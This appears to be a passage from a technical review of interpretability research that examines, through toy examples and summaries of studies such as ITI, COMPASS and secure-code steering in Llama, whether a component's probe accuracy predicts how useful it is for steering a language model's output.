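A toy model shows how much a component's probe accuracy can differ from its effect on the output. The model must output the exclusive-or of two random bits, $b$ and $c$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Head B carries $b$, head C carries $c$, and a later layer computes $b + c - 2bc$, which equals the exclusive-or. The text also contains the answer as a hint, which head A copies into a direction of the residual stream that no later layer uses.

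| Head | What it carries | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The answer | 100% | 100% |
| B | The bit $b$ | 50% | 50% |
| C | The bit $c$ | 50% | 50% |

Top-K selection with $K=1$ picks head A, but steering it has no effect because $g^\top Q\theta$ is zero. The model can't do the task without heads B and C, yet they score the same as heads that carry no information, because each bit alone is equally likely to go with either answer. If we replace head B's output with zero, the model outputs $c$, which is right half the time. If we replace it with its average, ½, the model outputs ½ whatever $c$ is. More data would only make the researcher more certain that head A is the best.

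A linear probe on B and C together can do a little better, classifying at most three of the four combinations correctly. But logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, ends up with weights of zero and does no better than guessing. A small nonlinear probe classifies all four correctly.

The example also shows that a head can be necessary without being useful for steering. No constant shift to head B pushes the model towards one answer, because raising $b$ raises the output when $c$ is 0 and lowers it when $c$ is 1. The gradient for $b$ is $1-2c$, which averages to zero, so a researcher who averages signed gradients over many prompts would miss B and C as well. Averaging the gradients' absolute values avoids the cancellation. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked learned features in Gemma-2-9B this way, and the ranking had a correlation of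 only 0.10 with the weight a truth probe gave the same features.

Real networks are unlikely to contain an exact exclusive-or, so the toy model shows what can go wrong but not how often. The general weakness of scoring variables one at a time has long been known. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives small examples in which a ranking of single variables misleads because it leaves out how they combine. In one, two variables with independent noise each separate the classes by 2 standard deviations. Either one looks redundant given the other, but together they separate the classes by $2\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations, which raises the best accuracy from 84% to 92%.

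In the ITI experiments, the joined probe reached 84.4%, only slightly above the best single head. If LLaMA-7B had a second head as accurate as the best one, with independent noise, the pair should reach about 91%. Either the best heads tend to fail on the same examples, or 4,700 training pairs were too few to fit the joined probe's 131,072 weights.

### Signals that are readable before or after the model uses them

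Information can stay in the activations after the model has used it, or appear there before it affects anything. Something like Head A can therefore occur, even though training does little to encourage a model to write information that it never uses.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that a probe can do well on vectors that don't affect a model's prediction and can do poorly on vectors that do. They studied an image model they had trained to count squares and rectangles. The model keeps one vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector (the CLS token) from which it predicts the count. They trained probes to read the count from these vectors at every layer. They also patched vectors from an image with one object into the model's run on an image with two, and the reverse, to see whether the prediction changed.

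In the final layers, probes on image patches that contained an object read the count with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those vectors no longer changed the answer. After the last attention step, nothing carries information from a patch to the summary vector, so $g$ is exactly zero there. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from object patches, yet moving one of those vectors between images could change the prediction from 1 to 2. Probes also read the count from the summary vector with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that vector changed the answer only in the last few layers.

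Ranking these locations by probe accuracy would put the final-layer patches near the top, even though editing them is useless, and the middle-layer patches well below them. Huang and Chang checked the pattern on 20 pairs of images, using one small model and one very artificial task. They call their account of how the count moves through the model preliminary.

A language model can also fail to use information that a probe decodes perfectly. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", in which John is the one leaving although Mary is the nearer noun. Qwen3-14B picked the right paraphrase for 58.3% of these sentences, while a linear probe on its activations identified the right person in all of them. There were only 24 such sentences, and the probe's score is the best across all layers and several combinations of token positions,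 so it is subject to the winner's curse. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the score is optimistic. Still, a gap of 10 sentences out of 24 is large, and on the sentences the model got wrong, its answer contradicted information available in its activations.

### Attention, token positions and nonlinear codes

An attention head's output is a weighted average of vectors from other positions in the text. The head computes the weights separately, and they determine where it attends. A probe on the output uses only the average, so it may miss a head whose main contribution is to attend to the right positions.

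Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied this in two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. The models had to close nested brackets in the right order, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that carried depth did not reduce those models' accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen attention link cut it by 1.4 points.

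A researcher looking for the parts of this model that best reveal depth would have found a real signal and missed the step that the answer depends on. But when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the attention computation, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where the layer attends, so the failed ablation doesn't prove that depth is irrelevant. The models are also tiny, and their task has a single correct place to look, which favours attention as the explanation. However, Sharma and colleagues saw a similar result on simple English sentences, where blocking attention from the verb to its subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

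Steering with ITI has a related limitation, because ITI adds its vector to a head's output after the head has computed its attention weights. The edit can't change which tokens that head attends to from the current token. It can only affect attention in later layers or at later tokens.

A probe score also depends on which token is probed. Li and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the answer. A head that matters while the model is processing the question, or choosing its first word, may carry nothing about truth by then. In the counting model, vectors in the same layer could change the answer at some positions but not at others.

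A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores nonlinearly, as the toy model's two bits show. A more flexible probe, such as a small MLP, may recover it. But a flexible probe can learn to solve the task on its own, which makes its accuracy harder to interpret.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe is doing. One of their tasks was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, out of 45 possible tags. For the matching control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

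$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Unlike the shuffled labels in a permutation test, these random labels are consistent, so memorising them in training pays off on new sentences.

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, an MLP probe labelled 97.3% of words correctly in part-of-speech tagging and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe did almost as well at tagging, at 97.2%, but got only 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. The MLP's high score is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Limiting the MLP to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly reduced its tagging accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

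Control tasks can also reverse a ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. If so, a researcher who chose the first layer for its accuracy may have chosen the layer where words are easiest to identify.

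*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, so a real tagger has to use the context to tell which it is. In the control task, the word always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise it. Because the control is a different and in some ways simpler kind of problem, the size of the difference in accuracy between the two tasks is hard to interpret.

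A control also has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer when patched in. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

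None of these controls tests causal effect. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reasonably takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property, but a model can encode a property without using it. Head A in the toy model carries the answer and nothing else, so a probe on it would score 100% on the real task and about 50% on random labels, the best possible result on a control task.

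### Steering that works where decoding fails

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) mostly did not find support for its initial hypothesis that steering fails where the model lacks the relevant information. The study covers 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving the first letter of a word, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf computed a function vector, which is the average difference in the residual stream between prompts with worked examples and prompts without them. Adding this vector to the residual stream on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

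Nadaf checked whether the answer was decodable using the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer and needs no training. A task counted as decodable if the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10% of the time at the best layer, and as steerable if steering accuracy was above 10%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both decodable and steerable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable, and 1 was neither.

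The clearest case was country capitals on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88.0% of the time, while the logit lens found it in only 5.6% of cases at any layer. Nadaf also reports a lower steering accuracy of 66.5% for this task and model, which is still far above the logit lens figure.

The logit lens is a limited decoder, so Nadaf also trained MLP probes, each with a control probe that learned a random reassignment of answers to inputs. The MLP probes beat their controls by at least 5 percentage points, the threshold for success, in five of the 10 cases. On first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the logit lens scored 8.1%, the MLP probe 91.2%, and its control 34.6%. At that layer, the model was storing the letter in a form that its own output step couldn't decode.

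Without the controls, Nadaf would have counted six more successes, one for each model, on the task of naming an object's colour. The MLP probes placed the right answer in their top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but the control probes did so 88% to 99% of the time. There are few common colours, so a probe that learns the most frequent ones can list ten of them and usually include the right answer without using any information about the object.

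Five cases remained in which steering worked and no decoder could find the answer, but three of these were object colour. Where guessing common colours already succeeds almost 90% of the time, a probe that really did read the colour would have little room to beat its control. The failure to decode is therefore weak evidence in those three cases. The other two, first letters on the base Llama model and synonyms on the instruction-tuned Mistral, are more convincing. (The number of cases also depends on which part of the paper one reads. A separate check, which corrects each layer's scale and offset before applying the logit lens, starts from 14 steerable but undecodable cases and resolves one.)

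Nadaf proposes that a function vector specifies the task and later layers then compute the answer. This fits the finding that steering worked best early in the model, while answers became readable only near the end. On this account, the decoders were applied to a different label from the one the vector carries, the answer "Paris" rather than something like "name the capital". A probe trained to recognise which prompts contained worked examples would probably have done very well at layer 4, because the vector is the average difference between prompts with and without them.

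For top-K selection, this suggests that a component may be a good place to steer even if the researcher's chosen label cannot be decoded from it. The evidence is indirect, however, because Nadaf decoded and steered the whole residual stream, not individual heads.

### When hundreds of heads score 100%

Accuracy has a ceiling, and many heads can reach it at once. An appendix to *RealControlBench* counts how many of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B had perfect validation accuracy on each of its five instruction tasks:

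| Task | Heads with 100% probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Write in lowercase | 745 |
| Use no commas | 705 |
| Answer in one sentence | 682 |
| End with a fixed phrase | 650 |
| End with a question | 643 |

On every task, more than half of all the heads had perfect probe accuracy, so the tie-breaking rule chose all 48 heads that ITI steered. For the benchmark's safety tasks, that rule orders heads by layer number and then head number. With hundreds of tied heads, a rule like this takes all 48 from one end of the network.

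Each positive example was a question with an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase" added to it, and each negative example was the same question without the instruction. The researchers recorded activations just before the model began its answer. The probes' task was easy because they could succeed by detecting any trace of the extra sentence, so their accuracy is weak evidence that a head helps carry out the instruction. According to the appendix, surface cues of this kind are a plausible explanation, but the accuracy counts can't show which cues, if any, the probes used.

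Every other steering method in the benchmark also scored 0.0% on the fixed-ending task, on all three models, so ITI's failure there may reflect how hard it is to produce an exact phrase by steering. The lowercase task is a better comparison because steering can produce lowercase text. On Qwen3-8B, four methods that shift the whole residual stream at one layer scored between 82.0% and 89.5%, while ITI again scored 0.0%, even though 745 heads had perfectly accurate probes. The benchmark includes no other set of 48 heads, so the failure could come from the choice of heads or from steering so few of them.

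A larger validation set would break some of the ties. With 40 examples, a head whose true accuracy is 98% gets a perfect score about 45% of the time. But many heads might be so accurate that no realistic number of examples could separate them. Under the formula $\Phi(d/2)$, a distance of 6 standard deviations gives 99.87% accuracy and a distance of 8 gives 99.997%.

When many variables separate the classes perfectly, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) recommend ranking them by a correlation coefficient or by the margin, the gap between the closest examples of opposite classes. Ranking heads by $d$ would also break ties, but it would favour the heads that register the added instruction most clearly, and $d$ contains no more information about later layers than accuracy does. The *RealControlBench* appendix instead suggests using harder probe examples with controlled surface cues, and choosing heads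 by the measured effect of steering them on held-out examples.

Whole layers can also have tied probe scores. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes on the full residual stream of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, scored 100% at all 32 layers, although steering had by far its clearest focus at layer 5. A weaker probe, which read only the position along a single direction, was informative only in roughly the first half of the layers. It scored 100% at layer 5, so it narrowed the search to a region containing the right layer but couldn't identify that layer.

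## Whether top-ranked components matter most to the output

Researchers can test a probe ranking by changing the ranked components and checking whether those with the most accurate probes affect the output most. Most tests so far have found little or no link between probe accuracy and effect on the output, in models ranging from a tiny transformer trained on a number game to a 12-billion-parameter language model. However, nearly all of these tests leave room for doubt, and in a few settings the highly ranked components were good places to intervene.

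### Early tests on neurons and image classifiers

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT for grammatical properties such as tense and gender. The first sorts neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe. The second adds neurons one by one, each time choosing the one that most improves a Gaussian probe. The third uses no probe and sorts neurons by how much their average activation differs between labels. The Gaussian probe was generally more accurate than the linear one, although a control task like Hewitt and Liang's suggested the Gaussian probe was partly memorising words.

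To see which neurons the model uses, the researchers moved the values of the top-ranked neurons away from the average for one label and towards the average for another, then checked which word the model predicted. An edit succeeded if it changed only the intended property, for example by turning "sleeps" into "slept". They reported results for English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender in three layers each. The bell-curve ranking had the lowest success rate, or tied for it, in eight of these nine cases. For Spanish gender in the last layer, its success rate was 16% after changing 110 neurons, compared with 26% after changing 130 for the linear probe's ranking and 35% after changing 60 for the ranking without a probe.

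The more accurate probe therefore gave the worse list of neurons to edit. But the ranking without a probe had a built-in advantage, because it ranks neurons by the difference between their averages, largest first, and the edit moves each neuron in proportion to that difference. The linear probe's list usually had the most overlap with this ranking, so it may have shared some of the advantage. All three lists still did better than chance. Editing random neurons caused few extra errors, and editing the lowest-ranked ones caused none.

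Antverg and Belinkov learned much less from zeroing neurons, because they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without raising the model's error rate, whichever ranking they used.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probes with ablation in four image classifiers. They divided the units in each layer into 16 equal groups by average activity and by selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of image than to others. They trained a linear probe on each group, then zeroed that group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

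Probes did well on units that respond strongly to the class and also on units that respond strongly to everything else, but zeroing the second kind did no damage. Most of the damage came from zeroing groups that were both selective and very active. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, zeroing one such group dropped "bookcase" nearly 300 places in the output ranking.

The test itself may explain part of this pattern. Zeroing changes a very active unit much more than a barely active one, and units that respond to everything except bookcases are barely active when the image shows a bookcase. Replacing each unit's activation with its average would have been a fairer test of those units.

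### Probe rank and knockout effect in a code-writing model

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, ran a more detailed test on attention heads. They wanted to know which of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct affect whether the model writes secure Python code. They studied five types of vulnerability:

- path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder
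- cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's script run in someone else's browser
- code injection, which runs text from a user as if it were part of the program
- improper certificate validation, which skips the check on a server's identity
- unsafe deserialisation, which loads data in a way that can run code hidden inside it

The model wrote ten answers to each programming prompt, and CodeQL, a program that scans code for known flaws, labelled each answer safe or vulnerable. Pairing safe and vulnerable answers to the same prompt gave 4,260 pairs. For each vulnerability type, Yan and Yao averaged each head's activations over the answer, trained a linear probe for each head on 80% of the pairs, and ranked the heads by probe accuracy on the other 20%.

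They then took the 256 heads with the most accurate probes and zeroed them one at a time. Rather than have the model write new code, they gave it a safe and a vulnerable answer to the same prompt and measured how probable it found each one. Write $\ell(r)$ for the average log-probability per token that the intact model assigns to an answer $r$, and $\ell_{-h}(r)$ for the same quantity with head $h$ zeroed. The head's knockout effect is the average, over pairs, of

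$$\big[\ell_{-h}(\text{safe}) - \ell_{-h}(\text{vulnerable})\big] - \big[\ell(\text{safe}) - \ell(\text{vulnerable})\big]$$

A negative value means that the model leans less towards safe code without the head, so the head was promoting safe code.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. The correlation between probe rank and knockout effect was between −0.072 and 0.023 for all five vulnerability types, and none of the values differed significantly from zero.

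For each type, the head with the largest effect was between about 65th and 250th in the probe ranking. ITI's usual choice of the top 48 heads would have missed all five. This is weak evidence by itself, because all five would fall outside the top 48 about one time in three if probe rank were unrelated to effect. The result is consistent with a ranking that carries no information about effect.

### How much the cut at 256 heads could hide

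One objection is that Yan and Yao tested only components in the top quarter of the probe ranking. Restricting the sample this way weakens the correlation between probe accuracy and any other measure, because the remaining accuracies vary less.

The size of this effect is easy to work out if probe accuracy and knockout effect follow a joint normal distribution across all 1,024 heads. The accuracies in the top quarter then have a standard deviation $s$ of about 0.49 times that of the full set. If the correlation across all heads is $\rho$, the correlation within the top quarter is

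$$r = \frac{\rho\, s}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2 s^2}}$$

| Correlation across all heads | Correlation within the top quarter |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | 0.43 |

After the cut, a correlation of 0.5 should still appear as about 0.27. With 256 heads the standard error is about 0.06, so a measured value of 0.07 would be more than three standard errors below that, and this would have to happen for all five vulnerability types. So the cut alone can't reduce a strong correlation to the values Yan and Yao found, though it could hide a weak one of about 0.15.

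Noise in the probe scores would shrink the correlation further. Code injection had 400 pairs, leaving 80 for validation. Those 80 pairs contain at most 160 pieces of code, so each accuracy has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. If chance errors make up half the variance in the measured accuracies, a true correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.35 across all heads and to 0.18 within the top quarter. One result near zero could then be due to chance, but five would still be surprising.

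A harder objection to answer is that knockout effects can be positive or negative. Some heads promote safe code and others promote vulnerable code, and a probe can be equally accurate on both kinds. If the heads with the most accurate probes had the largest effects, but half of them pushed in each direction, the correlation between probe rank and signed effect would be close to zero. This could well have happened, since Yan and Yao found heads of both kinds scattered across the model. Correlating probe rank with the absolute size of the effect would better test whether the top-ranked heads matter most.

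The 768 heads below the cut also remain untested. If their effects are mostly small, the probe ranking was a useful first filter, even though it failed to order the heads that passed by their effect on the output. But the untested heads might equally include the most influential ones in the model.

### Steering the two sets of heads

Yan and Yao also steered the model using heads chosen by probe accuracy and, separately, heads chosen by knockout effect. At each chosen head, they added the difference between its average activations on safe and vulnerable code, scaled by the head's standard deviation. They tested both versions on 274 new programming questions, using CodeQL to count the vulnerable answers and GPT-4.1 to judge whether the code correctly performed the requested task. The joint score is the share of correct answers multiplied by the share of answers without the vulnerability.

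| Vulnerability | Vulnerable, unsteered (%) | Vulnerable, probe-chosen heads (%) | Vulnerable, knockout-chosen heads (%) | Joint score, probe-chosen | Joint score, knockout-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
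| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 | 54.0 | 44.1 |
| Average | 41.9 | 33.1 | 21.1 | 42.2 | 42.2 |

Knockout-chosen heads gave fewer vulnerable answers than probe-chosen heads for every vulnerability type. Yan and Yao report an average gap of 14.6 percentage points, which matches their results only if certificate validation is left out. The average over all five types is 12.0 points. Most of that comes from cross-site scripting, where about 27 of 51 answers were vulnerable with probe-chosen heads and 9 with knockout-chosen heads. The gap for the other four types averages about 6 points. Those smaller gaps are uncertain because each type has only 51 to 70 questions, so one answer changes the rate by 1.4 to 2 points.

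The two sets of heads have exactly the same average joint score, so these averages give no reason to prefer either set for producing code that is both safe and working. Knockout-chosen heads made the code safer but broke it more often. For code injection, they lowered the share of correct answers from 25.5% to 9.8%, while probe-chosen heads left it unchanged.

The tuning also makes the comparison less certain. Yan and Yao tried four numbers of heads and five push strengths, then reported the setting with the best joint score on the same questions they used for the final results. Both methods had the same number of tries, so the tuning doesn't obviously favour either one, but it selected settings by joint score rather than by vulnerability rate. In the cross-site scripting test, the probe-chosen heads were pushed by 1 standard deviation and the knockout-chosen heads by 2. A stronger push on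 the probe-chosen heads might have removed more vulnerabilities but reduced correctness somewhat.

The knockout-chosen heads also came from the probe's top 256, so the experiment compares selection by probe accuracy alone with selection by probe accuracy followed by a causal test. A causal search over all 1,024 heads might have done better. The comparison also covers only one model, because Yan and Yao steered only knockout-chosen heads when they repeated their work on Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B.

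Their preferred method adds a second vector, for working code, at heads chosen by their effect on correctness. For unsafe deserialisation, it cut vulnerable answers to 0% and raised correct answers to 94.1%. This result shows the value of the second vector, but they didn't try that vector at heads chosen by probe accuracy.

### Steering towards correct maths answers

*COMPASS* ranks heads by an estimate of their effect on the output and includes ITI as a rival method. It labelled each maths problem by whether the model got it right when asked for a direct answer. For each head, it then computed the direction from the average activation on problems the model got wrong to the average on those it got right, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

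Their score for a head estimates how much a push along that line promotes the first words typical of correct answers. In their example, correct answers tended to open with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. They steered the eight highest-scoring heads in the last few layers, while their version of ITI steered the eight heads with the most accurate probes anywhere in the model.

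They tested both on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of arithmetic word problems, and on MATH-500, which is harder. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Unsteered | ITI | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
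| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

ITI helped in one case out of nine and hurt in the other eight, often badly. This is strong evidence that the eight heads with the best probes were poor targets for a large intervention. But those heads do influence the output, since intervening on them cut Gemma's accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.4% to 30.3%.

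The size of the losses is also partly due to the settings tested. The developers tried ITI at strengths from 8 to 32 standard deviations and reported the best result. A much lower strength would have left the answers almost unchanged, so including one would have brought ITI's worst reported results close to the unsteered scores.

Other differences between the two methods make it hard to attribute the result to the choice of heads alone. The main text describes ITI as pushing along the probe's own direction, but an appendix describes it as using the same difference of averages as COMPASS. If the main text is right, the methods differed in direction as well as in heads. In either case, only COMPASS was confined to the last layers.

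The label may also have been part of the problem. A probe applied at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model will answer correctly could just be detecting easy questions. Making a hard question look easy to the model wouldn't help it find the answer. The heads that COMPASS chose seem to work by making the model write out its steps. Llama's average answer on GSM8K grew from 93 tokens to 143.

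A cleaner test on MATH-500 compared steering the chosen heads with steering an equal number of randomly drawn heads from the same layers, in the same direction. Llama got 45.0% of the problems right with the chosen heads, 41.1% with random heads and 40.8% without steering. Steering the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7%.

The difference between chosen and random heads is about 20 problems out of 500. If the two versions of the model got different results on 100 problems, the standard error would be 2 percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but not certain. The unsteered score also varies within the study, from 42.4% in the main comparison to 40.8% in this one, a difference of more than a third of the gain from steering.

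The developers tuned the strength for the chosen heads and used the same value for the random ones. This probably gave the random heads a smaller total push, because strength is measured in units of each head's own variation, and the COMPASS score favours heads where one such unit moves the residual stream a long way. The developers matched the total size of the push when they compared different groups of layers, but not when they tested the random heads, which might have gained more at a higher strength.

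Even with these problems fixed, the random-head test would still evaluate COMPASS's own selection rule. It supports the idea that the choice of heads matters among the last layers. Testing the probe ranking the same way would require steering probe-chosen heads and random heads from the same layers in the same direction, and the study includes no such comparison.

### A small model where no choice of heads helped

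In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) did tune the strength separately for random heads. They trained a small four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters on a number game, in which the player combines six numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes out each step and can go back when it reaches a dead end. It solved about 71% of the test problems.

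Probes predicted from the activations whether the model's final answer would be right, with an AUROC that was above chance early in the solution and rose to about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then chose heads by the distance between their average activations for correct and incorrect reasoning, which is similar to ranking them by probe accuracy. They steered either these heads or the same number of random ones on 512 test problems, and varied how many heads they used.

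The heads with the largest separation had no consistent advantage over random heads. This is only weak evidence against the ranking, because steering hardly worked at all, and a good list of heads can't outperform a bad one when no edit helps. In a related test on 256 problems, the best edit corrected five answers and made three correct ones wrong. Pushing 22 heads at once along the probes' directions corrected three answers and made seven correct ones wrong. Even vectors that Nwadike and colleagues had optimised to make correct answers more likely gave no reliable improvement.

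So neither study measured a large effect against a tuned random control. COMPASS found a large effect but didn't tune the control, and the number-game study, which did tune it, had almost no effect to explain.

### The best layers to read and to steer

Choosing layers by probe accuracy is more common than choosing heads that way, and there are far fewer layers than heads to test. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested every layer of three models that accept text, sound and images, using emotions as the concept. For reading, they trained probes to recognise emotions in sound or images and measured how well the probes worked on text. For steering, they added an emotion's direction to the residual stream at one layer and had a separate classifier rate the emotion in the text the model wrote.

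| Model | Number of layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In each model, the best layer to read and the best layer to steer were between 7 and 10 layers apart. In Qwen, the best layer to read was the last one. Adding a joy vector there raised the rated probability of joy by 0.02, the same as adding a random vector. The formula for the effect of steering predicts this, because hardly any of the model's computation comes after that layer.

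Wang and colleagues' figure of a roughly 26-fold gap compares one layer with four layers steered together. Steering layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much as steering layer 27. Even this ratio is unreliable, because the effect at layer 27 is so close to zero that a small error would change the ratio greatly.

Wang and colleagues' correlations are less damaging to probe rankings than their paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, they set two criteria for saying that probe accuracy and steering effect diverge across layers: a correlation below 0.30, or best layers at least five apart. All three models met only the second. Layers with better probes tended to be better places to steer, so the ranking carried some information even though its top layer was a poor choice. In Qwen, probe accuracy had already reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, the best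 layer to steer. Choosing the earliest layer with a nearly perfect score would have worked there but failed in MiniCPM, where accuracy peaked nine layers before the steering effect did.

MiniCPM's result needs particular caution because when Wang and colleagues steered four of its layers together, the probability of joy rose by only 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero. The layer that seemed best to steer may therefore just be the one with the highest of 36 noisy measurements. This also weakens their conclusion that the best layers to steer lie in the same band in every model, around the middle or somewhat later, since only two models support it without MiniCPM.

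### When a high probe rank helps

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found that the same method produced one useful ranking and one useless one. They studied speech recognition systems that make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. They used probes to predict the speaker's sex, age or accent from each layer. They then shifted the activations of the group with more errors towards the average of a group with fewer, and counted the wrong words in the transcripts.

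In OpenAI's Whisper, researchers compared how well a probe at each layer identified the speaker's sex with how much steering at that layer reduced errors. The rank correlation was 0.004. Layer 9 had the best probe, and steering worked best at layer 23. The same comparison for age in HuBERT, another system, gave a correlation of 0.643, and the best layers for probing and steering were 13 and 12. A test of HuBERT on a second set of recordings, with steering along the probe's own direction, gave 0.507.

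One possible reason for the difference is that Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by less than 0.8 percentage points, while HuBERT's error rates for teenagers and people in their forties differed by almost 10 points. Because Whisper's gap was so small, most of the variation between layers in its steering results may have been noise, which no ranking could predict.

All these figures are very uncertain. With 25 layers, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.2, so Whisper's true value could easily be 0.3 or −0.3. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence than 25 unrelated layers would. The benefits were also small. In the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues picked for a second run, no group's error rate fell by as much as 0.7 points.

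They also found that steering can change a probe's output without improving the model's performance. In Wav2Vec2, a third system, they used a vector taken from a probe to push male speakers' activations towards the female average. The share of male speakers that the next layer's probe classified as female rose from 8% to almost 100%, but the model's error rate also rose slightly.

Probe accuracy can at least rule out components where the difference between class averages is mostly noise, as *IDEEA* argues. This would explain why the top-ranked neurons in Antverg and Belinkov's test did better than random ones, although the order among the rankings was poor. But once the classes are clearly separate, a slightly more accurate probe doesn't necessarily mark a better place to steer.

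The ranking may also do well when the probe's label closely matches the choice the model makes. Probe-chosen heads worked about as well as knockout-chosen heads for only one vulnerability, unsafe deserialisation, where they cut the vulnerable share from 64.7% to 23.5%. In about 71% of the training pairs for this type, the safe version replaced a dangerous function with a safe one. A head that encodes which function the code calls might also influence which one the model writes. But 58% of the code injection pairs had the same kind of fix, and probe-chosen heads had little effect on that type.

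It is also possible that many other sets of heads would have worked equally well for unsafe deserialisation. Yan and Yao say that steering random heads did not reduce vulnerabilities, but they give no figures. They argue that a random set would almost never include any of the heads that matter, but two sets of 64 heads drawn at random from 1,024 share four on average. Without results for random heads, we cannot tell whether the probe ranking found good heads for this vulnerability or almost any 64 would have worked.

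## What successful edits at the chosen heads prove

Researchers often support a probe ranking by editing the top-ranked heads. If the edit changes the model's behaviour as intended, they conclude that the behaviour is located in those heads. Wang and Veitch describe this argument as a template that many interpretability papers follow, and ask how much evidence the edit provides.

### The missing premise

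The argument works only if edits elsewhere would have done worse. Let $L$ be the localisation claim and $E$ the success of the edit. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(E \mid L)}{P(E \mid \text{not } L)}$$

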